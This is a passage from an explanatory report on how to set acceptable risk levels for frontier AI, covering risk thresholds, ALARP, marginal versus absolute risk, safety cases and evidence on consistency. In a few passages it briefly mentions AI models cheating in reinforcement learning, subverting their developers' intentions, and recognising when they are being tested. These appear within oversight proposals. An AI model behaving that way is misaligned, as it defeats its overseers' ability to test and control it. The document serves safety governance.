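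The second method, which the guide calls bootstrapping, starts from the risks that society already tolerates. If people accept a certain yearly chance of dying in a car, a regulator might allow a new technology that is no more dangerous. This has the advantage of drawing on real behaviour, but people may tolerate a risk because they have never heard of it or cannot escape it. Fischhoff warned that a standard based on involuntary choices would enshrine the injustices of the past. Frontier AI also has few close precedents. Cars kill people in many separate accidents, so public tolerance of driving is weak evidence of how people would regard a small chance of one accident that killed millions.

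Formal analysis, the third method, breaks a decision into options, consequences, probabilities and values, and calculates which option is best. It makes assumptions visible, so critics can see what would change the answer. But the result depends heavily on how analysts define the problem. Releasing a model may look best if the only alternative is never releasing it, but waiting may look best if a six-month delay for better safeguards is also an option. Uncertainty is often high in frontier AI, and harms are often hard to quantify. Ziosi and colleagues write that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for safety-critical decisions under either condition.

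Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that choosing a method for deciding what risk is acceptable is political, because each method favours particular interests and solutions. They recommended using several methods together and repeating analyses in response to criticism. This would also be a sensible way to set a pass/fail threshold for AI. Engineers could say what a limit would require in practice, comparisons with other risks could show whether it was far stricter or looser than limits accepted elsewhere, and a formal model could show which assumptions mattered most.

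### As low as reasonably practicable

Safety regulators often require operators to keep reducing a risk for as long as is reasonable, which avoids relying on a single level of acceptable risk. This requirement is usually called "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It typically applies to risks between an upper and a lower limit, as in the British nuclear industry. In British practice, the operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

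Suppose a safeguard would reduce the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by 0.01 percentage points, an expected saving of $1 million a year. A developer would have to adopt the safeguard if it cost $500,000 a year, and could refuse if it cost $50 million. At $3 million the answer is unclear, because the cost exceeds the saving but may not be grossly disproportionate to it.

ALARP has an advantage over a fixed pass line, which gives developers no reason to be safer than it requires. Under ALARP, if the $50 million safeguard becomes cheap next year, developers will have to adopt it even though nobody has changed the standard. Fischhoff noted that the British safety regulator called risks "tolerable" if people accepted them only until a better trade-off was available.

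The principle that risk should be reduced as far as reasonably practicable works best when an industry already knows which measures are effective and what they cost. Frontier AI developers often don't know how much a safeguard reduces risk, so they cannot show that its cost is out of proportion to its benefit. A company could also count lost market share as a cost, and argue that a month of extra testing was impracticable because a rival was about to release a similar model. A regulator would have to decide in advance whether such costs count.

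Precise rules can replace some of this judgement. Fischhoff suggested, among other things, requiring any additional measure that met an explicit test of cost-effectiveness, such as reducing radiation exposure for less than $1,000 per person-rem, a unit of the total dose a group of people receives. An AI regulator could similarly require any safeguard that prevented a simulated break-in for less than a stated sum. The rule would be easy to apply, but someone would have to justify the sum.

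### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's paper on risk thresholds examines these problems in frontier AI. A risk threshold limits harm directly, so a company can compare its risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons on the same scale and spend its safety budget where it will prevent the most harm. The company can also choose its own safeguards, as long as the remaining risk is low enough. A limit on the yearly chance of a disaster can stay in force even if the AI capabilities that could cause one change completely.

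The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art. Analysts in the nuclear and aerospace industries can usually specify in advance how a system might fail and estimate the probability of each step towards an accident. General-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended environments, so analysts cannot draw up a similar list of failures. According to an account by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD's AI unit, some experts at the AI Action Summit thought this view was pessimistic, because the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds. That is a good reason to start work on risk thresholds, but not to rely on today's estimates.

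Unreliable estimates also make a threshold easier to manipulate. If competent analysts put the yearly chance of a disaster between 0.1% and 5%, and the limit is 1%, a company that wants to release its model can choose analysts whose estimates fall below the limit. Numbers can also create false confidence. The summit's participants warned that probabilities can hide how much a threshold depends on value judgements.

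Even with perfect estimates of risk, regulators would have to weigh a system's harms against its benefits, as Fischhoff argues, and decide how much developers must spend on reducing risk, which ALARP leaves to judgement. Uncertain estimates add a third trade-off. A regulator may have to choose between a system with a well-understood 0.5% risk and another whose risk is probably 0.1% but could be 5%. It could reasonably choose the second because its best estimate is lower, or the first out of caution. Better measurement may reduce this uncertainty, but it would not show how to weigh medical progress against the chance of a pandemic.

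Because of these difficulties, Koessler and colleagues want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, with risk thresholds informing release decisions but not determining them. Uncertainty about risk still affects where the capability thresholds are set, but the argument over it happens before a company has a finished model waiting for release. Risk thresholds could play a more direct part if risk estimates improved.

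### Tiers, safety buffers and red lines

The Oxford meeting considered a scheme with more than one threshold. Caputo and colleagues describe risk tiers, which are categories of expected harm with responses set in advance, and which might run from "acceptable" through "risky" and "dangerous" to "unacceptable". In one of their examples, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm or a 1% chance of a serious harm might be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the insignificant harm or a 5% chance of the serious one might be unacceptable. If a system fell into a high tier, its developer would add safeguards to move it to a lower one, and could not deploy it if the safeguards were not enough.

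The memo recommends different methods for different risks to deal with poor estimates. Analysts should estimate likelihood and severity where possible, and the memo describes cybersecurity as a promising field for this because of its long record of incidents. Where numbers would be too uncertain, the tiers should be based on representative scenarios, with the complete scenario as the top tier and partial versions as lower ones. Tiers based only on capabilities are the last resort. This approach is more realistic than demanding a probability for everything, but it makes risks harder to compare. For example, it is hard to say whether a partial loss-of-control scenario is worse than a 1% chance of a costly cyberattack.

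The memo also calls for safety buffers, so that measurement error does not put a borderline system into too low a tier. The buffers should be larger where measurement is poorer and the possible harm is more severe. In the invented cyberattack test, suppose that regulators consider an average of up to five break-ins in 500 acceptable. A system that averages eight has about a 19% chance of passing if the pass line is five, but only about a 1% chance if it is two. However, with the lower line, an acceptable system that averages three would fail 58% of the time instead of 8%. A larger test would reduce both kinds of error, so a developer who wanted a smaller buffer could pay for more test networks.

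Some people would prefer to prohibit certain risks outright. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as categorically intolerable. Those treaties ban identifiable weapons, whereas an AI developer can almost never prove that its system has no chance of contributing to a catastrophe. A ban on any such chance would rule out every frontier system. Regulators would have to say what probability was too high or ban a specific ability, and either way they would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

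A standard must also combine different risks. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and either omit the total risk or leave it implicit. Some industries follow a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a safety improvement in one place can offset an increased risk in another. Under this principle, an AI company might claim that better protection against cyberattacks made up for weaker protection against biological weapons. Anyone who rejects that trade-off will want a separate limit for each risk, but may still need a limit on the total.

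### Marginal and absolute risk

The total matters even more when many companies release systems, and a limit on each system's marginal risk does not control it.

Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe starts at 1%, and a standard allows each new system to add up to 0.1 percentage points to the current level. Twenty systems that each add the full amount would all pass, and together they would raise the yearly chance to 3%. If it stayed there, the probability of at least one catastrophe over ten years would be about 26%, compared with about 10% at the original level. An absolute cap of 1.5% on the yearly chance would have stopped releases after the fifth system.

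The result also depends on how regulators express the limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase means far more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. If each system could raise the existing risk by 10% instead of adding 0.1 percentage points, the first release would have the same effect, but twenty releases would bring the yearly chance to 6.7%. The table compares these rules and a case in which later systems add much less risk than the first.

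| Systems submitted | Each adds 0.1 points | Each adds 0.1 points, with a cap of 1.5% | Each adds 10% of the current risk | First adds 0.1 points, later ones 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.14% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 1.19% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 6.7% | 1.29% |

The last column illustrates the strongest argument for judging systems by marginal risk. If attackers can already use one system, a second with the same abilities may help them very little. Refusing to allow the second system would then deprive people of its benefits for almost no gain in safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It treats the added risk as minimal if a model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Models more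 capable than the best closed models would receive the most intensive testing, and those well below that level would receive a lighter check.

The comparison has to be with systems that are equally useful to an attacker. A hosted model may have the same abilities as an open-weight one, but its developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access. People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep it, and may later improve it or remove its safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore accepts that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm may follow.

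The marginal risk argument is also weaker when several companies use it at once. If two developers are about to release equally dangerous systems, each can say that its own release will add almost no risk because the other system will be available anyway. If both go ahead, their decisions together create the danger that each called unavoidable. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. A regulator with authority over both developers could stop both releases, so it has less reason than either company to accept the argument.

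Some company policies have included marginal risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allowed the company to consider its marginal risk relative to competitors when justifying a deployment. The framework also mentioned balancing safety with innovation but did not specify a method. If companies can justify deployments by comparison with competitors, one company's release could make the next company's release easier to justify. Ziosi and colleagues compare this possibility to a frog in slowly heating water, because the total risk could rise without anyone noticing.

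A fixed baseline would prevent this drift. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. If AI regulators instead compared every system with the level of risk on a fixed date, they could add up the increases since then. A limit on that total would work like an absolute cap.

Under the cap, the first five developers in the example use up the whole allowance, and the sixth must stay out even if its system is safer than theirs or far more useful. Regulators could reserve part of the allowance for later systems, or require companies to withdraw old models before releasing new ones, but they cannot recover any of the allowance from open-weight models that people have already downloaded. They would also need an estimate of the total risk, which is harder to obtain than a comparison between two models. A limit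 on marginal risk may therefore be the more practical test for an individual system, but regulators would still need to check the total periodically and tighten the limit if necessary.

### Who may set the level

Companies know the most about their own systems, and in 2025 Caputo and colleagues found that companies were largely setting risk levels themselves in the absence of regulation. In their memo, they argue that governments and public deliberation should settle how much risk society accepts. Competition gives companies a reason to cut corners, and people outside them bear much of the risk without having any say. Koessler and colleagues also regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

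But a government agency does not automatically know what the public wants. Fischhoff thought that surveys would often record half-formed opinions on such unfamiliar questions. He suggested a panel more like a jury, which would give a random sample of citizens time and help to work out which trade-offs they found acceptable. The agency would decide which kinds of risk and benefit the law allowed the panel to consider, and scientists would later apply the panel's rules to particular technologies. For AI, the panel could consider how large a chance of a major cyberattack would be tolerable in return for specified benefits. Security specialists would then work out how many simulated break-ins corresponded to that chance.

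This division is reasonable but cannot be complete. Fischhoff and colleagues observed in their 1980 guide that people's values influence which facts they look for, and that facts in turn shape their values. The specialists would have to decide which attackers to include in their model and how cautious to be when evidence is missing, and those choices could change the limit as much as the panel's answer. The panel or an elected body should therefore see the consequences of the main assumptions before anyone sets the pass line.

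The public also has to stay involved after the first decision. The participants at the AI Action Summit wanted governments, developers, civil society, academics and the public to take part continuously in setting thresholds. A group that accepted a certain risk when AI mainly helped people write emails might change its mind once AI ran power stations or discovered medicines. A regulator could ask a panel to reconsider the acceptable level of risk every few years, and sooner after a serious accident, while testers updated the technical details more often.

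National authorities have the best claim to set an acceptable level of risk for their own citizens, but a catastrophic failure could kill people in countries that had no part in the decision. It is unclear which society Fischhoff's phrase "every member of society" refers to. If it means one country, a government could accept a risk because its own companies and workers would receive most of the benefits, even though foreigners would bear much of the danger. An international agreement on the most severe risks would have a stronger claim to legitimacy, but governments that disagree about the benefits of AI may find it hard to agree on a number.

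## Safety cases as a form of case-by-case review

A safety case is a developer's written argument that a particular system poses no more risk than a regulator has decided to accept. A reviewer decides whether the argument is convincing, whereas a pass/fail standard applies the same test to every developer. Safety cases are the strongest alternative to a general standard because they give case-by-case judgement a definite structure and require the developer to prove that the system is safe.

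Safety cases became popular partly because people were dissatisfied with fixed rules. Britain formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that their products were safe by following detailed design rules, but a company could follow every rule and still overlook a danger that none of them covered. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that such rules did not encourage companies to assess safety comprehensively.

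### Objectives, arguments, evidence and scope

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives are the requirements a system must meet to count as safe enough, such as a limit on the yearly chance of a disaster. The scope covers the system and how it is used, including who has access and which safeguards are running. The evidence consists of test results, expert reports and similar material. In the arguments, the developer explains why this evidence shows that the system meets the objectives within the scope.

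In a safety case, a developer must explain why its test results, or its compliance with its own safety policy, mean that the risk is acceptable. Submitting the results or proof of compliance is not enough. If a model broke into four of the 500 simulated networks in the hypothetical cyberattack test, its developer would have to argue that such a model is safe to release. Under a pass/fail standard, the drafters decide once, for all developers, whether a model with that result is safe to release.

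Once the developer has written the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide on deployment. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the developer shows otherwise.

### An example: help for novices with biological weapons

Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives novices no meaningful help with a biological weapon. This is an inability argument, a claim that the model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm. The case in the table is invented, except for the numerical limit in the objective, which comes from an illustration by Buhl and colleagues.

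| Part | The developer's case | A reviewer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anyone with a free account can use the model on the company's servers for one year, but nobody outside the company can retrain it | Users may connect the model to better tools during the year, or someone may steal it |
| Objective | The release adds less than one in 10 million to the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people | The limit ignores smaller attacks |
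| Arguments | Novices almost always fail at one laboratory step, and the model does not help them with it | The objective covers all attackers, but the argument covers only novices |
| Evidence | In a trial with harmless materials, 5 of 50 novices completed the step with the model's help, and 3 of 50 did so with only the internet | The trial was too small |

The objection to the evidence is the most damaging. The difference between 5 and 3 could easily be due to chance, so the developer might report that the model had no significant effect. But if the model really doubled the success rate from 6% to 12%, a trial with 50 people in each group would detect the difference less than one time in five. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 350 people in each group.

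The reviewer would also want to know how the trial relates to the limit of one in 10 million. A simple estimate of the added risk is

A × p × (r − 1),

where A is the number of novices who try to carry out an attack each year, p is the chance that each would succeed without the model, and r is the factor by which the model multiplies that chance. If 10 people try, each has a one in 100 million chance, and the model doubles it, the added risk is exactly one in 10 million. If 50 people try, the risk is five times the limit. The trial provides some evidence about r but none about A or p, and the model might also encourage more people to try.

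The reviewer can reject the case without proving that the model is dangerous. The developer could then run a larger trial, restrict access to the model, or add safeguards and argue that they prevent misuse. A safety case can also become outdated, because users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release. Buhl and colleagues suggest allowing for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and requiring a new safety case once the model has improved by more than that.

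### Advantages over a fixed test

A developer can tailor a safety case to the system under review. If its next model helps novices, the inability argument will no longer work, but the developer can argue that its safeguards are effective or that the model will not use its dangerous abilities. If a regulator's standard were a trial with novices, the regulator would have to rewrite the standard to allow either argument. With a safety case, the developer can also use new testing methods as soon as they are available, if it can persuade the reviewer that they work.

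Writing the argument down can also expose gaps. In the example, the mismatch between "all attackers" and "novices" is obvious once the objective and the argument are side by side. It would be much harder to notice in a long report listing the results of dozens of tests.

### Review, comparison and bias

These advantages depend on good reviewers. A reviewer of the example has to understand laboratory work, statistics, AI testing and how attackers behave. Buhl and colleagues warn that companies and regulators still need to build the capacity to review safety cases effectively. They also acknowledge a criticism from older industries that safety cases can give false assurance because adequate ones are very hard to write or check. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they work.

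Approvals are also hard to compare. One developer might rely on a trial with novices and another on interviews with biologists, and both might persuade their reviewers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the vocabulary is inconsistent too, so two teams may mean different things by a "robustness claim". An outsider who learned that both models had been approved would not know which was safer, or whether one reviewer had been more lenient.

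The developer is also arguing for its own product. It chooses which tests to run, and if it ran three trials, it could build its case on the most favourable. Independent testing can reduce this bias. The AI blogger thezvi reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months to test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. A safety case could well depend on such a claim, so having an outsider test it is valuable.

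The assessors' independence has limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi praised the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

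### Safety cases without safety engineering

Some safety engineers think that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without the work that should lie behind it. Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering and law at the University of York, explain that engineers in other industries develop a safety case from the start of design until the system is retired. They look for hazards early, change the design to reduce them, and keep updating the argument. Most work on safety cases for frontier AI concentrates on whether to deploy a finished model. Aircraft engines, by comparison, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and a bird-strike test is only one step in the argument for their safety.

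In the biological weapons example, the trial shows at most that the developer looked for a problem and did not find one. A developer following the York group's advice would have started before training, perhaps by deciding which biology papers to leave out of the data and checking on smaller models whether this worked. If the trial later proved flawed, the safety case would still have some support.

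Feakins and colleagues warn that neglecting these earlier stages could lead to "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They also find a weakness in the argument that AI should have safety cases because other safety-critical industries use them. If AI developers do not adopt those industries' methods, the industries' record is poor evidence that safety cases will work for AI. This is a serious objection to the argument from precedent, but it weakens the claim that writing out an argument exposes gaps less, because that claim does not depend on the record of industries such as nuclear power.

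According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They reply that a proper safety case requires developers to collect evidence about risks throughout development, so his criticism applies mainly to how AI researchers have used the idea so far.

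Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Data61, part of the Australian research agency CSIRO, argue that AI developers cannot simply copy other industries because they discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. This is besides the difficulty of listing in advance how an AI system might fail. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may also find that the model has changed without warning. AI developers therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished system. They still need to pay attention to the earlier stages, though, and the York group accepts that AI needs some new techniques. Buhl and colleagues also note that developers in some fields begin a safety case before they build the system and update it throughout its life. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much to emphasize each stage.

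### Reusable templates

A template can make safety cases more consistent by giving developers a standard outline to fill in. Researchers have written one for arguing that a model is not capable of serious cyberattacks. Lee and colleagues propose a larger library of standard types of claim, argument and evidence, with patterns for recurring problems. One pattern is for systems with no agreed standard of correct behaviour, so the developer has to argue that the new system is no riskier than an existing one. Their case study is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, so it provides little evidence of how well the templates would work for catastrophic risks.

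A template for the biological weapons example might require every developer to report novices' success rates with and without the model, and the smallest improvement that its trial would detect 80% of the time. A reviewer could then see that one company's trial would reliably detect a doubling of the success rate, while another's would reliably detect only increases of fivefold or more. Lee and colleagues also propose a shared registry of verified safety cases, which would let oversight bodies compare systems and trace changes between versions.

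If the template also set the largest improvement allowed, it would be close to a pass/fail standard. Feakins and colleagues object to an earlier proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards, because safety cases are supposed to fit their context and change over time. This objection is much weaker against a template that covers only what developers must report. A regulator could also let developers depart from the template if they explained why another method was better, but reviewers would then have to judge some cases without a ready comparison.

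### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI applied the idea to training, before a model is ready for release. The company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, which can also teach it to cheat or act without permission. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

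OpenAI's guidelines cover how developers train a model to behave as intended, contain it, and monitor it. They are also meant to counter the bias of a team that wants its own training run to go ahead. 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a different team member must write a "dissent report" on possible weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check whether the case is valid. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

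OpenAI combined this judgement with some fixed rules. A run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that developers should also set thresholds for blocking a run when models recognise that they are being tested.

The proposal partly meets the York group's criticism because it requires developers to examine safety before a model is finished. But The Indian Express noted that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. Feakins and colleagues had criticised an earlier proposal for separate safety cases for different stages because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. For example, a model that is safe in a sealed training environment may be dangerous once employees connect it to their email.

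The guidelines might also be inadequate even if OpenAI followed them completely. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi called them a good aspirational list, but did not think completing it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the power to stop a run did not rest with one level of management. He also wanted the company to treat any attempt at misconduct as an incident, even if its safeguards stopped it.

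In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and described a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal use and then to public release. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access.

### The need for a criterion of "safe enough"

A word like "sufficient" leaves open how much risk is acceptable. In the biological weapons example, the case fails if 50 people try to carry out an attack each year. If the developer had chosen a limit of one in 100,000, the same model would pass by a wide margin on the same evidence. A developer using a safety case therefore still has to decide how much risk is acceptable when choosing the objective.

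A regulator could set one objective for every frontier system and let developers use safety cases to show how they meet it. This would stop companies from choosing objectives to suit their own models. The objective would be a general standard, and only the proof would vary from case to case. Safety cases would keep most of their flexibility, though reviewers would still have to decide whether an argument about such small probabilities was convincing.

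OpenAI has since proposed a different combination of capability limits and case-by-case review. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants shared limits on how capable AI systems may become, and wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to exceed one. Whether a developer's case succeeded would depend on what "adequate" means. For the first limit, OpenAI suggests criteria that focus on how well people can monitor the model. It leaves open who would enforce the limits.

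Even the limits would be difficult to set. OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains models make from reasoning step by step. Two equally dangerous models could therefore fall on opposite sides of a limit, so that only one developer would have to make a safety case.

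## Studies of consistency and public trust

Supporters of general standards often claim that such standards treat like cases alike and that people trust them more than an official's private judgement. Researchers have tested parts of both claims, mostly in psychiatry, nursing homes, nuclear power and transport. For AI, surveys cover what experts and the public want from safety rules, but there is much less evidence on whether passing a test would make people trust a system.

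### Formulas and expert judgement

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting how patients, students or prisoners will behave. An expert can read someone's test scores and history and form an overall impression, or a clerk can enter the same information into a formula that weighs it the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and the formula almost always did at least as well as the expert.

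Four decades later, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Formulas were clearly better than experts in 64 studies, experts were better in 8, and the two were roughly tied in the other 64. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues estimated that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

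A formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same information, while experts disagree with each other. *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same imaginary customers separately. The typical gap between two underwriters was 55% of their average price, equivalent to one charging $10,000 and the other $17,600. The company's executives had expected a gap of about 10%.

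Disagreement like this would matter a great deal in case-by-case review of AI. Suppose any qualified reviewer has a 70% chance of approving a certain borderline system. Two reviewers working separately would reach opposite verdicts 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so approval would depend heavily on who reviewed the system. Under a pass line, two officials with the same test result must give the same verdict.

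Experts also tend to be too sure of their judgements. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) describes a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. In other experiments, people gave ranges that they thought were 98% certain to contain an unknown quantity, but the true value fell outside those ranges 20% to 50% of the time, instead of 2%.

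In another experiment, Slovic and his colleagues showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start and asked how complete it was. People who saw a version with half the causes missing rated it about as complete as others rated the full version. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did little better. A reviewer who reads a developer's list of the ways its model could cause harm may likewise fail to notice what is missing. The drafters of a pass/fail standard could also make this mistake, and every later test would then repeat it.

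### Why the results may not carry over to catastrophic risk

The formulas in these studies were usually based on records of past outcomes. A parole service that has released 5,000 prisoners can find out which ones committed another crime, work out which facts predicted it, and adjust its formula. It can then test the formula on the next 1,000. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, because there is no record of past cases.

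Formulas can predict poorly when an outcome is rare, even if researchers have many recorded outcomes to study. In *Meta-analysis of longitudinal cohort studies of suicide risk assessment among psychiatric patients*, Large and colleagues pooled studies that had sorted patients into higher and lower risk groups. The odds of suicide were almost five times as high in the high-risk group, but results varied widely between studies and had not improved over time. If 1% of lower-risk patients died by suicide, a little under 5% of high-risk patients would, so more than 95 out of 100 people labelled high-risk would not die that way. A rule that barred every AI system with a similar warning sign could wrongly fail a great many systems.

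In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes found that even crude formulas, such as adding up the relevant factors with equal weights, often predicted outcomes better than experts did. A regulator could score AI systems this way on hacking ability, access and weak safeguards, but without accident data it could not check the scores against known outcomes, as Dawes did with his formulas. Dawes also relied on people who knew which factors mattered and whether each made the outcome more or less likely, and experts still disagree about some of this for AI.

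Researchers fit most of these formulas to data, whereas a committee would probably choose an AI pass line by argument and compromise. The limit of five break-ins in the hypothetical cyberattack standard would make decisions consistent even if it were the wrong limit. The research on formulas therefore supports the claim that a pass line would treat like cases alike, but it is only weak evidence that decisions would be better.

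Cybercrime has a long record of incidents, so a regulator could compare systems' test scores with how often investigators later found criminals using each system. If the scores closely matched criminal use, the case for a fixed pass line would be much stronger for ordinary cybercrime than for an engineered pandemic.

Meehl also recognised that a formula can miss a decisive fact. A formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, when he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the injury should ignore the formula. But experts tend to see such exceptions too often, and they lose the formula's advantage by overriding it. This supports letting reviewers block an AI system that has passed, but only for a specific danger they can describe in writing, not for general unease.

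### Nursing homes and the number of rules

*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) found that nursing-home inspections were more consistent under broad standards than under detailed rules. The sociologist John Braithwaite and the psychologist Valerie Braithwaite had expected the opposite when they began studying the inspections in the late 1980s. They compared Australia, which had 31 broad standards, with the United States, where most inspectors had to check over a thousand regulations. The Australian standards included such vague requirements as a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity.

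In each of 50 nursing homes in two Australian states, an experienced nurse carried out an inspection at the same time as the government's team, without discussing the standards with them. The nurse and the team then each rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". Their total scores had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and this rose to 0.96 after they compared notes. On the homelike environment standard, they independently gave the same rating in 88% of homes.

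The American figures come from three earlier studies in which two teams inspected the same homes.

| Place | Homes | Second inspection | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (two states) | 50 | Same visit | Reliability of 0.93 for total scores |
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month later | Both teams cited 8% of the problems that either found |
| Tennessee | 21 | After one day | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |
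| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | Same visit | Both teams cited 58% of the problems that either found |

The table exaggerates the contrast, because the Australian and American figures measure different things. Suppose two inspectors check the same 500 rules and each cite 10 violations, with only two in common. They agree on 2 of the 18 violations that either cited, or 11%, but they give the same answer on 484 of the 500 rules, or 97%. The delay between visits also lowered agreement in Wisconsin, so the fairest comparison is probably with New York and Massachusetts. The Australian result is still impressive, because the raters agreed about as well on poor ratings as on good ones and so did not reach a high score merely by passing nearly everything.

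Researchers in Wisconsin had pairs of professionals rate nursing homes on only 11 criteria, and the ratings had a reliability of 0.78. In a later sample of 65 homes, a version of this simple measure had almost no relationship with the number of violations government inspectors recorded. National differences cannot explain this result, because the evidence all comes from within the United States.

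Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 103 inspections in the two countries to find out why the detailed rules worked so badly. American inspectors could not keep a thousand rules in mind, so they forgot some and used others repeatedly. Having more rules also gave them more discretion. They often decided that something was wrong and then looked for a rule to cite, and they could record one problem as a minor breach, a serious breach or both. In one home, the food was so bad that the team did not have time to investigate it properly, so they marked every dietary rule as "met" and left the problem to a specialist who came two weeks later.

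The Australian teams, by contrast, discussed the evidence for and against each of the 31 standards and had to explain their ratings to the home's managers. The industry, unions and consumer groups had helped negotiate the standards, and 93% of nursing directors had taken a course on them. The broad wording worked partly because people already shared an understanding of it.

The study has two weaknesses. The second rater was one person, not a full team, although Braithwaite and Braithwaite thought that this probably reduced agreement. More seriously, both raters always came from the same state, and the Braithwaites suspected that inspectors in different states would have interpreted the standards quite differently. If so, AI regulators in London and Washington could each apply a phrase like "adequate safeguards" consistently and still reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

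These findings are evidence against having too many requirements. They do not favour case-by-case judgement over general standards, since the 31 Australian requirements applied to every home. The warning applies less to a single limit on simulated break-ins, or to automated testing, because a computer running 500 tests won't skip any. It applies more to the parts of an AI standard that people have to check, such as how well a company protects its model or responds to misuse. If drafters add a clause to close every loophole, inspectors may start choosing which clauses to enforce.

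Inspectors can agree with each other and still be wrong. As Braithwaite and Braithwaite point out, a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long gives consistent measurements that are always wrong. Two laboratories could agree perfectly on an AI system's test score even if the score had no relation to real attacks.

### What people accept

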